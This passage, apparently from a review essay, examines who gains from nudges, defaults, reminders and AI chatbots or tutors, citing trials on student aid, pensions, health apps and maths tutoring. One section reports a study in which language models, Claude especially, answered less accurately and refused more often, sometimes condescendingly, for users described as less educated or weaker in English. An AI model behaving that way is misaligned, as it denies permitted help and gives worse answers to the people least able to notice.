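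Yadlowsky and colleagues add a check on the ranking itself. They rank people by predicted benefit and compare the average gain in the top group with the average gain overall. If the top tenth gains 12 points on average and everyone gains 6 on average, the ranking has an advantage of 6 points at the top tenth. Averaging this advantage over all possible cut-offs, such as the top 20% or 30%, gives one version of the rank-weighted average treatment effect. A closely related version, the Qini coefficient, gives more weight to the larger cut-offs. In simulations, the plain average is better at detecting a small minority who respond strongly, and the Qini coefficient is better when effects vary across most of the population.

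A rank-weighted effect of zero can mean either that the treatment works equally well for everyone, or that its effect varies and the ranking doesn't identify the people it helps most.

Yadlowsky and colleagues applied this check to two large trials of intensive blood-pressure treatment, one with 9,361 people and the other with 4,733. They tested five ways of ranking patients, including a causal forest and two standard scores for heart risk. When a ranking had to be learned from data, they trained it on one trial and tested it on the other. None of the five did significantly better than a random order in either trial. Earlier papers had reported differences between patients in the same data, but Yadlowsky and colleagues say that correspondence with those papers' authors uncovered problems that would tend to invalidate some of those findings.

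The method can find differences when the sample is big enough. In data from the advertising company Criteo, a ranking learned from 320,000 people and tested on another 320,000 clearly identified people on whom the adverts had more effect. Companies that influence behaviour online often have samples that large, but health trials rarely do.

### Who gained from the student-aid reminders

The New York experiment lies in between. The behavioural-science organisation ideas42 ran it with the City University of New York among 25,167 community-college students in 2017 and 40,638 in 2018, none of whom had renewed their application by February. The control group got the college's usual emails. The other students also got scripted messages, such as a warning that they would probably pay more for college if they didn't renew. On average the reminders raised on-time filing by 6.4 percentage points in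 2017 (from 37% to 43%) and by 12.1 points in 2018 (from 38% to 50%).

The forest's estimates for 2017 run from about 0 to 15 points. In the calibration test, the slopes for the two years lie between 0.55 and 0.79, so the differences are real but smaller than the forest predicted. Athey and colleagues also sorted the students into quarters by predicted benefit, using information the colleges had before the semester. In 2017, the second quarter gained 1.8 points more than the lowest, the third 6.3 more and the top 4.9 more, so the order was roughly right, except that the third quarter gained more than the top. The rank-weighted test showed a significant advantage over random order in three of four analyses.

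Spring enrolment was the most useful single predictor of how much a student gained from the reminders. Students who had dropped out gained less, although the reminders worked for some of them too. Athey and colleagues found no evidence that the reminders discouraged anyone from filing.

They then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the colleges had been able to remind only half of the students. They could work this out without a new experiment because the reminders had been assigned at random, so among the students any rule would pick, some had received reminders and others had not.

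| Who gets the reminders | Filing on time | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% | 0% |
| The half least likely to file without them | about 38.5% | under a third |
| A random half | about 39.9% | 50% |
| The half with the highest benefit according to the forest | 41.2% | 68% |
| The half with the highest benefit according to a simpler model | about 41.7% | 75% |
| Everyone | about 43.4% | 100% |

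Reminding the students least likely to file did much worse than choosing students at random, even though they might seem to have the most to gain. Reminders seem to have raised filing by about 4 percentage points among those students and by nearly 10 among the half more likely to file. The best results came from reminding students with a middling chance of filing first and those with the lowest chance last. These results show which students respond to reminders, but not whom a college ought to help when the students in greatest need are not the ones who benefit most.

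The simpler model in the table predicts each student's chance of filing without the reminders, then assumes that the reminders multiply everyone's odds of filing by the same factor. (The odds are the chance of filing divided by the chance of not filing.) It beat the forest because it had much less to learn. Predicting who files is fairly easy, since every student in the control group provides an example. Learning how the effect varies is much harder, because each estimate is a difference between two noisy rates and the true differences are modest. The confidence intervals for the two rules overlap (60% to 77% of the full gain for the forest, 67% to 84% for the simpler model), so the size of the lead is uncertain. In simulations, the forest beat the simpler model once effects varied about three times as much as they seemed to in the real data. The simpler model's advantage grew when Athey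 and colleagues halved the sample.

### The same push can produce unequal gains

The simple model can explain why students in the middle would gain most, even if all students respond to a reminder in the same way. Suppose that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of acting by 1.5. This is plausible, since the overall filing rates in New York imply a factor of roughly 1.3 in 2017 and 1.6 in 2018.

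| Would act anyway | Acts with the reminder | Gain in points | Gain relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3% | 2.3 | 46% |
| 20% | 27.3% | 7.3 | 36% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 | 20% |
| 70% | 77.8% | 7.8 | 11% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 | 3% |

Someone with a 50% chance of filing has odds of 1, which the reminder raises to 1.5, or a 60% chance. Someone with a 5% chance has odds of 0.053, which rise to 0.079, or a 7.3% chance. One way to picture this is that everyone has some inclination to file, and the reminder adds the same small amount to it. That is enough to get people who were close to filing to file, but not those who were far from it, and those who were going to file anyway don't need it.

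This matters for the claim that AI influence favours the self-regulated. If 50% of people with strong self-regulation and 5% of people with weak self-regulation would do a task unprompted, a reminder that works equally strongly on both groups could add 10 percentage points in the first and 2.3 in the second. A researcher who saw the self-regulated gain about four times as much might conclude that they are more receptive. On an easier task, which 90% of the strong group and 50% of the weak group would do anyway, the same reminder would add 3.1 points in the strong group and 10 in the weak group, and the researcher would conclude that reminders help those who struggle. The reminder is equally strong in both cases, and the gains differ only because the groups start from different rates.

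Poor self-regulation may well be why someone starts at 5%, so character can still matter. But a gap in gains does not by itself show that one group responds better to the influence. The gap would have to be larger than the starting points can explain.

Who benefits most also depends on the scale. In the table, people in the middle gain most in percentage points, people at the bottom gain most in relative terms, and everyone gains the same in odds. Percentage points are the right measure of how many people change their behaviour, but a company could use relative gains to say truthfully that its reminders did most for the people least likely to act.

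The Criteo data fit the same pattern. Fewer than 5% of users visited the advertiser's site, so nearly everyone's chance of visiting was far below 50%, where a constant factor gives larger gains to people who start higher. Ranking users by how likely they were to visit without the adverts did nearly as well as ranking them by estimated effect. The losses in Haryana's well-vaccinated villages don't fit, because a factor above 1 can't reduce anyone's chance of acting. If those losses are real, something other than the starting point must explain them.

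### Feedback after an online depression test

Health researchers have started to use causal forests on digital programmes, usually with much less data than the student-aid study had. Klee, Jaeger and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Effects of Automated Results Feedback After Online Depression Screening*, reanalysed DISCOVER, a German trial of adults who had at least moderate depressive symptoms on an online questionnaire. None had been diagnosed with or treated for depression in the previous year. One group got no feedback on their result. A second got automated feedback with advice to see a doctor or therapist. A third got the same feedback, tailored to each person's symptoms and treatment preferences. Six months later, neither kind of feedback had made a difference to depression on average.

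An average effect of zero could mean that the feedback helped some people and upset others. Klee and colleagues used 946 participants, fitted forests on half of them and checked the results on the other half. They found no evidence that the forests could rank people by how the feedback affected them. The rank-weighted effect on the 27-point depression scale was −0.48 points for the standard feedback (95% confidence interval −1.62 to 0.67) and 0.06 for the tailored feedback (−1.21 to 1.33). A useful ranking would have produced a clearly positive number, because higher scores are worse and the ranking began with the people whom the forest expected to do worst with feedback. The forests' predictions were also no better than assuming the same effect for everyone.

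The trial is too small to support Klee and colleagues' reading of this as a sign that no hidden subgroups respond differently to feedback. Each comparison with the control group involves about 630 people, and only half of them, about 315, are used for checking. In that half, the average effect of the standard feedback has a standard error of 0.55 points. For a quarter of those people it would be about twice as large, giving a margin of error of more than two points in either direction. The analysis would therefore probably have missed a two-point rise or fall in depression caused by feedback in one participant in four, though it does make very large differences unlikely.

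Klee and colleagues also suggest that what they call control beliefs may be harmful. People who believed more strongly that treatment could help them seemed to do worse with feedback, which, if true, would count against the idea that people with a sense of control gain most. But for the standard feedback, the evidence is one p-value of 0.03 among four characteristics, calculated on the same half of the data that the forest had used to pick out those four. In the other half, they found that strong believers were more common among people with the least favourable predictions. That finding only describes the forest's predictions, which had already failed the checks.

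One result for the tailored feedback should also be treated with caution. People in the quarter with the second most favourable predictions did better with it, but people in the most favourable quarter did not. A real difference would normally be clearest in the top quarter. The three comparisons also produced twelve results, one for each quarter, so one good result would not be surprising by chance.

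### A blood-pressure programme in Japan

Some researchers want to use such estimates to decide who gets help. Under the "high-benefit approach", a doctor or insurer gives priority to people with the largest predicted benefit instead of those at highest risk. Kanai, Miki and colleagues (2026) present their study of Japanese employees, *Heterogeneous associations of a mobile health-based disease management program on uncontrolled hypertension*, as an illustration. The six-month programme combined a habit-tracking app with 12 phone calls from health professionals. Some of the study's researchers work for PREVENT, the company that provides the programme.

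In this non-randomised study, insurers invited people with high blood pressure, diabetes or abnormal blood fats, and the researchers compared 127 who took part with 2,965 who did not. They arranged the records to resemble a trial, which is called target trial emulation. They then used a mix of prediction models to predict everyone's risk of uncontrolled blood pressure a year later, once as a participant and once as a non-participant. The difference between the two predictions is a person's estimated effect. It resembles the first part of the doubly robust score, m(x, 1) − m(x, 0), without the correction for the model's prediction errors.

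On average, taking part was associated with a risk of uncontrolled blood pressure 5.2 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 6.0). That interval is far too narrow. The reported figures imply that about 22% of participants would have uncontrolled blood pressure, and with 127 people the sampling error on that share alone is about 7 points either way. Adjusting for people's characteristics can reduce the error somewhat, but not to the 0.8 points either way that the interval implies.

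Kanai and colleagues then grouped people by their estimated effects and found two clusters. The programme was associated with a risk 17 points lower in one cluster and 10 points higher in the other. They write that the higher risk "should not be interpreted as evidence that the program was harmful", and read it as a sign that people in that cluster respond little to app-based coaching.

The researchers are right to doubt that the programme raised anyone's blood pressure, but their interpretation is inconsistent. People who don't respond have an effect of zero, but the estimate for this cluster is 10 points in the wrong direction, and its reported interval (8 to 12 points) excludes zero. If the method is too weak to show harm in one cluster, it is also too weak to show a 17-point benefit in the other. The averages imply that the cluster with the bad estimate holds more than two-fifths of the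 sample, so the problem isn't limited to a few unusual cases.

A simpler explanation is that both figures mostly reflect noise. Sorting people by noisy estimates always produces a high group and a low group, even if the people do not really differ. Kanai and colleagues did not check their results on held-out data, so this explanation cannot be ruled out.

The study's description of who benefits also has problems. It reports that nonsmokers gained more, but its table lists 71% of the high-benefit cluster and 90% of the other cluster as current smokers, while only 21% of the whole sample smoked. The numbers would make sense if that column counted nonsmokers. In that case, the high-benefit cluster has a higher share of smokers than the other, and the reported finding is reversed.

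The high-benefit cluster also contains more people who said they intended to improve their habits (92% against 72%). Kanai and colleagues conclude that the programme works best for people who are ready to change, but admit that such people may simply use it more. The finding gives only limited support to the idea that digital programmes favour the motivated, because 91% of participants already intended to improve their habits, and the programme excluded people who doctors or insurers thought might find steady participation difficult. Only nine participants said they did not intend to change, so the models' predictions about unmotivated people in the programme are based largely on those nine, who had signed up anyway.

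## Why does influence sometimes favour the self-regulated and sometimes the reverse?

The reminders in New York did little for the students least likely to file, while the vaccination campaign in Haryana seemed to help most in the villages furthest behind. The leading explanation is that influences differ in how much work they leave to the person. Those that require initiative, attention or follow-through favour people who have these traits, and those that remove the work favour people who lack them.

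An invented example shows how one mechanism can produce both results. Suppose joining a company pension takes six steps: reading the letter, understanding the options, choosing one, finding the form, filling it in and sending it off. A worker with strong self-regulation has a 90% chance of completing each step, and a worker with weak self-regulation has a 60% chance. The first worker then has a 53% chance of completing all six steps (0.9⁶), and the second has a 5% chance (0.6⁶).

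| What the employer does | Steps left | Strong worker joins | Weak worker joins | Gain, strong | Gain, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 53% | 5% | | |
| Makes sure everyone reads the letter | 5 | 59% | 8% | 6 points | 3 points |
| Also explains the options and picks one | 3 | 73% | 22% | 20 points | 17 points |
| Also hands over the form | 2 | 81% | 36% | 28 points | 31 points |
| Enrols everyone automatically | 0 | 100% | 100% | 47 points | 95 points |

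Removing one step helps the strong worker more, because the weak one usually fails at one of the remaining five. The weak worker gains more only once the employer has removed four steps. With other numbers the switch would come earlier or later, but in any task with many steps, a little help favours people who would have managed most of it alone.

The same arithmetic applies to harmful defaults, so the people who gain most from a good default should lose most from a bad one. If the employer puts everyone into a high-fee fund and getting out takes six similar steps, 53% of the strong workers get out, compared with 5% of the weak ones.

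### Defaults, good and bad

A default is the option people get unless they choose another. It is the best-known kind of nudge, a change to how a choice is presented that leaves the options and their prices alone. *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?* (Mrkva, Posner and colleagues, 2021) reports six studies of who responds to nudges. In the first, 825 adults made five financial decisions, such as which of two credit-card debts to pay off first, each with one answer that would save the most money. For each decision, the researchers randomly preselected the right answer, a wrong answer or nothing, and told participants they could change a preselected answer. Participants chose correctly 78% of the time with the right answer preselected, 71% with nothing preselected and 62% with a wrong answer preselected.

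The defaults affected the half of participants with lower socioeconomic status more than twice as much as the other half. They also had more effect on people with less financial knowledge and on people with weaker number skills. This was true of both harmful and helpful defaults, so the harmful ones widened the gap in decision quality and the helpful ones narrowed it.

People with little financial knowledge start with fewer right answers, which can produce unequal gains by itself. But Mrkva and colleagues compared odds, which allow for different starting points, and less knowledgeable participants were still easier to influence. The estimates imply that preselecting the right answer multiplied the odds of a correct choice by about 2.2 for someone one standard deviation below average in financial knowledge, and by about 1.2 for someone one standard deviation above.

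Another of the studies tested three kinds of help with 428 people: preselecting the best option, listing two good options instead of ten, and sorting a list of ten from best to worst. Preselection raised correct choices from 40% to 55%, and the shorter list raised them from 43% to 68%. Part of the gain from the shorter list is due to chance, since a guesser is right half the time with two options and a tenth of the time with ten. Sorting made no significant difference (46% against 43%). That fits the effort explanation, because people still have to work out that the best option comes first. Across all three kinds of help, people with lower status or less financial knowledge gained most.

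The pattern has exceptions. Numeracy made no difference in the study with 428 people, perhaps because the researchers measured it with only three questions. In a later study that included 75 business-school students, status made no difference, although financial knowledge still did. The kind of knowledge also matters. When 305 people answered questions about avoiding COVID-19 in April 2020, the defaults had more effect on those with weak health numeracy, but financial knowledge made no clear difference.

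Mrkva and colleagues also looked at a real decision, using a survey of 753 Americans whose employers had automatically enrolled them in a retirement plan. Nearly half had kept the default contribution or investments, and people with lower status were more likely to do so. This doesn't show that the default helped them. Mrkva and colleagues point out that typical default contributions of 3% or 6% of pay are probably too low for many workers. Saving can also be the wrong choice for someone who needs the money for this month's rent, but inertia may keep her enrolled.

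One answer to that problem is to enrol by default only the groups whose members are likely to benefit. For someone who would never fill in the form, such a default could help much more than a reminder. But the employer would have to know who benefits, and care about helping them. A company that profits from the fund's fees could use the same data to enrol the people least likely to leave.

These studies are better evidence about knowledge and status than about self-regulation. In one supplementary study, Mrkva and colleagues adjusted for conscientiousness, a personality trait close to self-regulation, and the differences by financial knowledge and numeracy remained. They also offered some participants a 2-dollar bonus for correct answers. The bonus raised the time people spent on the questions from 87 to 126 seconds, but accuracy rose only from 48% to 51%, which could be chance. Trying harder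 doesn't help much if you don't know how credit-card interest works. Defaults probably also help people who know the right answer but never get round to acting on it, but these experiments did not test that, because choosing the right answer took a single click.

### Labels and reminders that leave the work undone

A calorie label saves a diner much less effort than a default does. She no longer has to guess the calories, but she still has to care about them, choose the lighter meal and give up the one she wanted.

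Thunström (2019), in *Welfare effects of nudges*, asked 417 American adults to imagine a restaurant meal with a friend and choose between shrimp pasta and meatballs with pasta. She told them that one meal had 1,000 calories and the other 500, but not which. The survey then assigned 1,000 calories to whichever meal each person preferred. Half of the participants were told that their favourite had 1,000 calories before they said how much extra they would pay for it, a quarter were not told, and the rest could choose whether to find out.

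About 42% of people expected to feel good about getting the calorie information, 21% expected to feel bad and the rest were neutral. Bad feelings were typical of people with low self-control around food, and good feelings of people with high self-control. The label lowered what people would pay for the heavier meal, but by less among those with low self-control, the people it was supposed to help. They would also pay a little to avoid the information, whereas the average participant would pay 39 cents to have it.

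Thunström's participants only imagined the meal, so the results show what people expect to feel and choose. Still, this is one of the few experiments to measure self-control directly, and the label's effect differed by self-control but not by income. A researcher who had used income as a stand-in for self-control would have concluded that the label affects everyone equally.

Reminders can affect only the people who don't need them. Thunström, Gilbert and Jones Ritten (2018), in *Nudges that hurt those already hurting*, tested a reminder of what else people could do with their money, which was meant to curb spending. It reduced spending by "tightwads", who feel too much pain when they pay for something and already spend less than would be good for them, but had no effect on "spendthrifts", who feel too little. A second message, designed to encourage spending, had the same effect because participants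 took it as a reminder about spending.

The spending result fits half of the effort explanation. A reminder draws attention to a worry, so it works on people who already have that worry, but here those people ended up worse off. The number of users who change their behaviour can therefore be a misleading measure of an AI coach, since a budgeting app could reduce total spending mostly by frightening people who were already too careful.

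Nudges in grocery shops fall somewhere between a label and a default. Stuber, Beulens and colleagues (2024), in *Can nudge interventions targeting healthy food purchases in real-world grocery stores reduce...*, pooled four trials from the United States, England and the Netherlands. The shops made changes such as displaying fruit at the checkout, moving vegetables to more prominent places and putting up signs. Among 638 shoppers followed over time, these changes did not raise the share of purchases that were fruit and vegetables, and the result did not differ by education.

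This is only weak evidence against the idea that nudges help disadvantaged people most, because when a nudge affects hardly anyone, researchers have little chance of seeing whom it affects more. Most of the shops were also in disadvantaged areas, and two of the four trials were not randomised. Even when a shop moves its vegetables, shoppers still have to pay for them, carry them home and cook them. Mrkva and colleagues expect nudges to fail where the obstacle is something other than the choice itself, such as healthy food being too expensive or not sold in local shops.

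### Chatbots and people who haven't decided

A chatbot usually leaves its user to open it, describe the problem, judge the answer and act on it. (In tutoring, how much this matters depends largely on whether using the tutor is optional or required.) A good human counsellor takes over part of that work by noticing when a client isn't ready to act and talking about that first.

Early chatbots were bad at helping people who weren't ready to change. The University of Illinois' *Large language models can't effectively recognize users' motivation* describes how Michelle Bak and Jessie Chin tested ChatGPT, Google Bard and Llama 2 on 25 health scenarios, such as low physical activity or substance dependency. The imagined users ranged from people who resisted any change to people who had kept up a new habit for six months. The chatbots gave relevant information to users who had a goal and a commitment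 to act. They didn't recognise when users were resistant or ambivalent, and failed to offer information that might help those users think about the problem. For example, someone who sees no reason to exercise may need to hear what sitting all day does to the body before directions to a gym are any use.

Chin attributes the failure partly to language, since people who are only thinking about a change word their questions much like people who are about to start. If so, these chatbots favoured users who had already decided to change on their own.

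Later work suggests that this can be fixed. In *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025) adapted a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to counsel people who were ambivalent about their diet. They used motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change. Giving the model the role of a counsellor did not improve its replies, but adding examples from real counselling sessions, on top of background knowledge, did. In 27 written scenarios, the unmodified model connected a healthier diet with how users saw themselves about once in every two replies, compared with three times in every two for the full version.

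The researchers then recruited 26 people who meant to eat better within six months but not within the next 30 days. After a conversation of under ten minutes with the adapted chatbot, participants' intention to change their diet immediately rose, but their knowledge and perceptions did not. This is a tiny study of intentions, and most participants had university degrees. More importantly, the researchers selected ambivalent people and built the chatbot for them, so the study shows that a model can talk usefully to such people but doesn't test whether it can identify them.

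A much larger trial had the AI ask users about their motivation, so it didn't have to guess from their wording. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI*, randomly assigned 2,719 social media users in Britain and the United States to one of four conversations, lasting about 14 minutes, with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Two followed motivational interviewing, one concentrating on reasons to cut down on social media and the other giving equal weight to reasons for and against. In a third, the chatbot argued for cutting down, gave advice and pressed the user to commit to a plan. The fourth, for comparison, was about how people spend their day. In the three conversations about social media, the chatbot asked users how important cutting down was to them on a scale from 0 to 10.

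| Conversation | Motivation to cut down, straight afterwards | Motivation two weeks later | Change in reported daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons to cut down | +0.52 SD | +0.15 SD | −11 minutes |
| Reasons for and against | +0.21 SD | +0.07 SD | −12 minutes |
| Arguments and advice | +0.43 SD | +0.16 SD | −24 minutes |

All the differences are relative to the comparison conversation. Users reported their own screen time, and only 444 sent valid screenshots to check it against. In that group, reported and screenshot times correlated at 0.53, which is decent given that the phones and the survey counted slightly different apps.

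The advice conversation roughly doubled the drop in use, although another conversation raised motivation more. The effort explanation may explain why. In motivational interviewing, users have to come up with their own plan, whereas the advising chatbot offered two plans, asked the user to pick one and turned it into a firm rule. People who had the advice conversation were also 7.3 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to use a technical aid, such as their phone's built-in limits, which keeps working when their willpower fails.

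Before the conversations, 82% of participants said they spent more time on social media than they ideally would. Chopra and colleagues split people by the size of the gap between their actual and ideal use, which is a reasonable measure of weak self-regulation in this one area. All three conversations reduced reported use among people with a large gap, but only the advice conversation did so among people with a small gap. Part of this difference may arise because heavy users have more minutes to cut. The result is still evidence against the claim that AI coaching only works for people who already manage themselves well.

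It applies to people who know they have a problem and who completed the whole conversation as part of a paid survey. Many of them would not start a conversation with a free chatbot that they had to seek out.

### Worse answers to the same question

The effort explanation assumes that everyone who asks the same question gets equally good help. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found that this was not true of GPT-4, Claude Opus or the small Llama 3 8B. They gave each model 1,817 multiple-choice questions on school science and common misconceptions, and put a short biography of the user before each question, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin.

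On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with less education or weaker English than when given no user biography. On the science questions, the drop was clearest for Claude, and GPT-4's drop was small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy fell most for users with both less education and weaker English.

Claude also declined to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged the language condescending or mocking in about 44% of its refusals to less educated users. Sometimes Claude told a user that a question was outside their life experience, although it answered the same question correctly for others. People who get wrong answers this way are also likely to be among those least able to notice.

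The size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain. Hardly anyone opens a conversation with a biography, and language models wrote most of the biographies tested, some of which read like caricatures. But chatbots that remember earlier conversations may pick up a user's education and background without one.

All three models came out in 2023 or 2024, and much more capable ones have replaced them. Better models make fewer mistakes overall, which leaves less room for a gap on easy questions. But the refusals weren't mainly due to a lack of knowledge, so greater capability would not necessarily remove them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect the training process, because human raters with little expertise may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and a model may learn to avoid answering people it could mislead. Whether current models still do this is an open question, but anyone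 with access to one can test it by running the same questions with and without the biographies.

### Knowing when to take advice

How much people gain from good advice depends on whether they can tell when they need it. Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time. Someone who is right 60% of the time on his own would gain 20 percentage points by following it, but if he thinks he is right 90% of the time, he will ignore it and gain nothing. Someone who is right 85% of the time but doubts herself will follow it and lose 5 points.

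In an experiment by Andrew Caplin and colleagues, AI help improved the performance of less able people most, but among people of equal ability, it helped those who judged their own ability accurately more. Low skill does not stop people from benefiting as long as they know about it, which partly reverses the usual worry that AI fails the vulnerable. Noticing how well one is doing is also part of self-regulation, so weak self-regulation could reduce the benefit of AI even for people who use it every day.

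People seem to be poor judges of how easily others' suggestions move them. In their first study, Mrkva and colleagues asked participants to predict their chance of answering correctly with a right or a wrong option preselected. Participants expected almost no difference, predicting 65% and 64% on average, but their accuracy was 78% with a right option and 62% with a wrong one. Those with less financial knowledge, whom the defaults moved most, did not predict a bigger effect on themselves. A warning that users can change the settings is unlikely to protect people who don't realise the settings affect them.

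### When the outcome depends on someone else

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in which almost all of these causes could operate. For a month in 2025, half of the patients who booked online with certain doctors got a link to an AI chatbot and a message encouraging them to use it before the visit. They could describe their symptoms to the chatbot and get free, personalised advice. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits.

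Patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had access. Younger patients, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to use it. At this hospital, 44% of patients were farmers and the average age was about 45. The trial left out the third of visits made without an online booking, so the gap in reach across the whole hospital was probably wider.

When the chatbot mentioned antibiotics, it added a caution 88% of the time, but when it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 95% of the time. Six widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, also recommended tests much more freely than drugs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability, since a company is more likely to get into trouble over a drug than an unnecessary test.

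Access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. If access affected only the people who used the chatbot, their prescription rate fell by about 27 points. That is surprisingly large for conversations that averaged little more than one question and one reply.

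It is not yet clear whether the users were better off. China has a well-documented problem with overprescription, so fewer antibiotics may be good for patients, but some may have missed a drug they needed. Patients with access were also less likely to say they would fully follow the doctor's advice (84.5%, against 90% without access). Chen and colleagues warn that the chatbot could widen health disparities because its users were already advantaged. The data support the weaker claim that its influence reached advantaged groups more.

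The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere, and were largely absent among doctors who insisted on their own authority. The same doctors did not change how they treated patients without access to the chatbot, so the effects did not spread beyond its users. The effort explanation does not account for the doctor's attitude, because it is about what the user does. A farmer could open the link, describe his symptoms well and raise the chatbot's advice in a consultation that lasts nine minutes on average, and still leave with the prescription he would have got anyway, because the doctor did not want to discuss the advice.

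## Do AI tutors widen the gap between stronger and weaker students?

A school can make people use a tool, which the maker of a health app usually can't. If AI influence fails weaker people mainly because they have to take the initiative, a tutor that comes with the homework should help weak students more than one they have to ask for help. The closest tests of this are two five-week trials with physics students at a high school in south-west China, run in consecutive semesters and reported in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025).

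### Two physics trials in one school

In the first trial, every student had to report the problems they got wrong in their daily homework. One group got those problems back on paper two days and seven days later, with hints from an AI system and, in a separate booklet, the workbook's answers. The hints pointed out what the student had misunderstood and suggested where to start, but gave no solution. A second group got the problems and the workbook's answers without the hints, and a third got nothing back.

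In the second trial, students got help only if they asked for it. One group could hand in a problem and choose to receive a hint, an explanation of the concept or further exercises the next day. Another group could also hand in problems, but the system chose what to send. A control group could not request help this way.

Dai and colleagues divided students into thirds by their previous exam results. The table shows effects relative to the control group in standard deviations (SD), and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level. The questionnaire measured self-regulated learning in the first trial. In the second, it measured autonomy, the somewhat broader ability to take charge of one's own learning.

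| | Exam, lowest third | Exam, highest third | Questionnaire, lowest third | Questionnaire, highest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required reporting, AI hints | +0.67* | +0.11 | −0.31 | −0.48* |
| Required reporting, workbook answers only | +0.74 | −0.04 | −0.19 | −0.97* |
| Help on request, student chooses | −0.20 | +0.38* | −0.38* | −0.12 |
| Help on request, system chooses | −0.02 | +0.31 | no clear change | no clear change |

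A closer look only partly supports the first impression that required use of AI tutors helps weaker students and somewhat reduces stronger students' self-regulation, while optional use does the opposite.

The AI hints probably didn't cause the weak students' gain, because those who got only the workbook's answers gained just as much (0.74 SD, p = 0.051). If the gain is real, it more likely came from reviewing their own mistakes on a fixed schedule. The groups were also very small. In the first trial, the result for the lowest third compares 13 students who got hints with 10 who got nothing.

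The trials did not directly test the difference in gains between the lowest and highest thirds, on which the claim about the gap depends. In the first trial, the lowest third gained 0.57 SD more from the AI hints than the highest third, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard errors, of about −0.2 to 1.3. In the second trial, the highest third gained 0.57 SD more than the lowest when students chose their own help, with an interval of about 0.15 to 1.0. The trials therefore provide fairly good evidence that optional help widened the gap but weak evidence that required use narrowed it.

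The losses in self-regulation may extend beyond the highest third. With AI hints, the lowest third also reported less self-regulated learning, and their loss of 0.31 SD is statistically indistinguishable from the highest third's 0.48 SD. The same is true of autonomy in the second trial. Across both trials, seven of the 36 estimates for thirds of the sample were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about two. Some of the seven are probably real, but we can't tell which.

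No one randomly assigned students to required or optional use. The two trials also differed in the kind of help they offered, the questionnaire they used and the classes that took part. In the second trial, only about 48% of the students with access ever asked for help. The middle third made the most requests (9.0 on average, against 6.3 in the highest third and 4.4 in the lowest) but gained nothing, so the number of requests doesn't explain who benefited.

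### Sierra Leone

The best evidence of widening comes from a much larger trial in which students used the tutor as part of their lessons. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, a randomly chosen half of the classes spent two of their four weekly maths lessons using a Gemini chatbot feature that mostly asks guiding questions. The teacher introduced the topic, students worked on it with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. About 69% of students reached the 12 hours the researchers had asked for, which is unusually high for educational software.

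An outside firm wrote and marked the maths tests. Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 SD more than the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). This extra gain was 0.195 SD larger for each additional SD in a student's starting score (0.07 to 0.32). On these figures, the extra gain was about 0.45 SD for a student one SD above the average and about 0.06 SD for a student one SD below it. Gemini doesn't seem to have harmed the weaker students, but they fell further behind their stronger classmates.

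Google concedes that the tool widened the gap and suspects that low motivation and weak reading and computer skills held the weaker students back. Teachers also mentioned gaps in reading and computer skills. Working in pairs may have contributed if the stronger partner did most of the thinking. Partners took turns typing, but they shared a device, so Google could not link conversations to individual students.

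### A tutor that students ignored

In Tennessee, the obstacle was getting students to use the AI tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools among students who were behind in maths and already had a daily remedial session. In each school, one or two grades were randomly assigned to spend those sessions on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. The other grades carried on as before, in most schools with some other maths software.

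The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, which is about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Message records from the second year suggest that the tutor, Khanmigo, may have added little because students didn't use it much. Although 96% of students tried it at least once, the median student messaged it on only a third of the days on which they practised, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students messaged no more than before.

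Students had to attend the session but did not have to ask for help. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that a keen student could use the technology as a good tutor but most students don't use it that way. According to LA School Report, Stanford researchers found a similar problem elsewhere. Students spent about two minutes a week on an AI tutoring programme in one district and about five in another, when the schools expected two 30-minute sessions.

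The Tennessee trial can't show whether Khanmigo favours strong students, because it included only students who were behind. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable difference in benefit between those with higher and lower starting scores, though the trial could reliably have detected only a large difference. A programme that reaches only weak students would, if anything, narrow the gap between them and other students, in this case by at most 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year.

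### Trials in which weaker students did as well or better

A Python course in Taipei produced the opposite pattern to the one in Sierra Leone. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 770 students who took the course over five months in ten high schools. All of them had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a real effort. Half of the students got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the order for each student in the other half.

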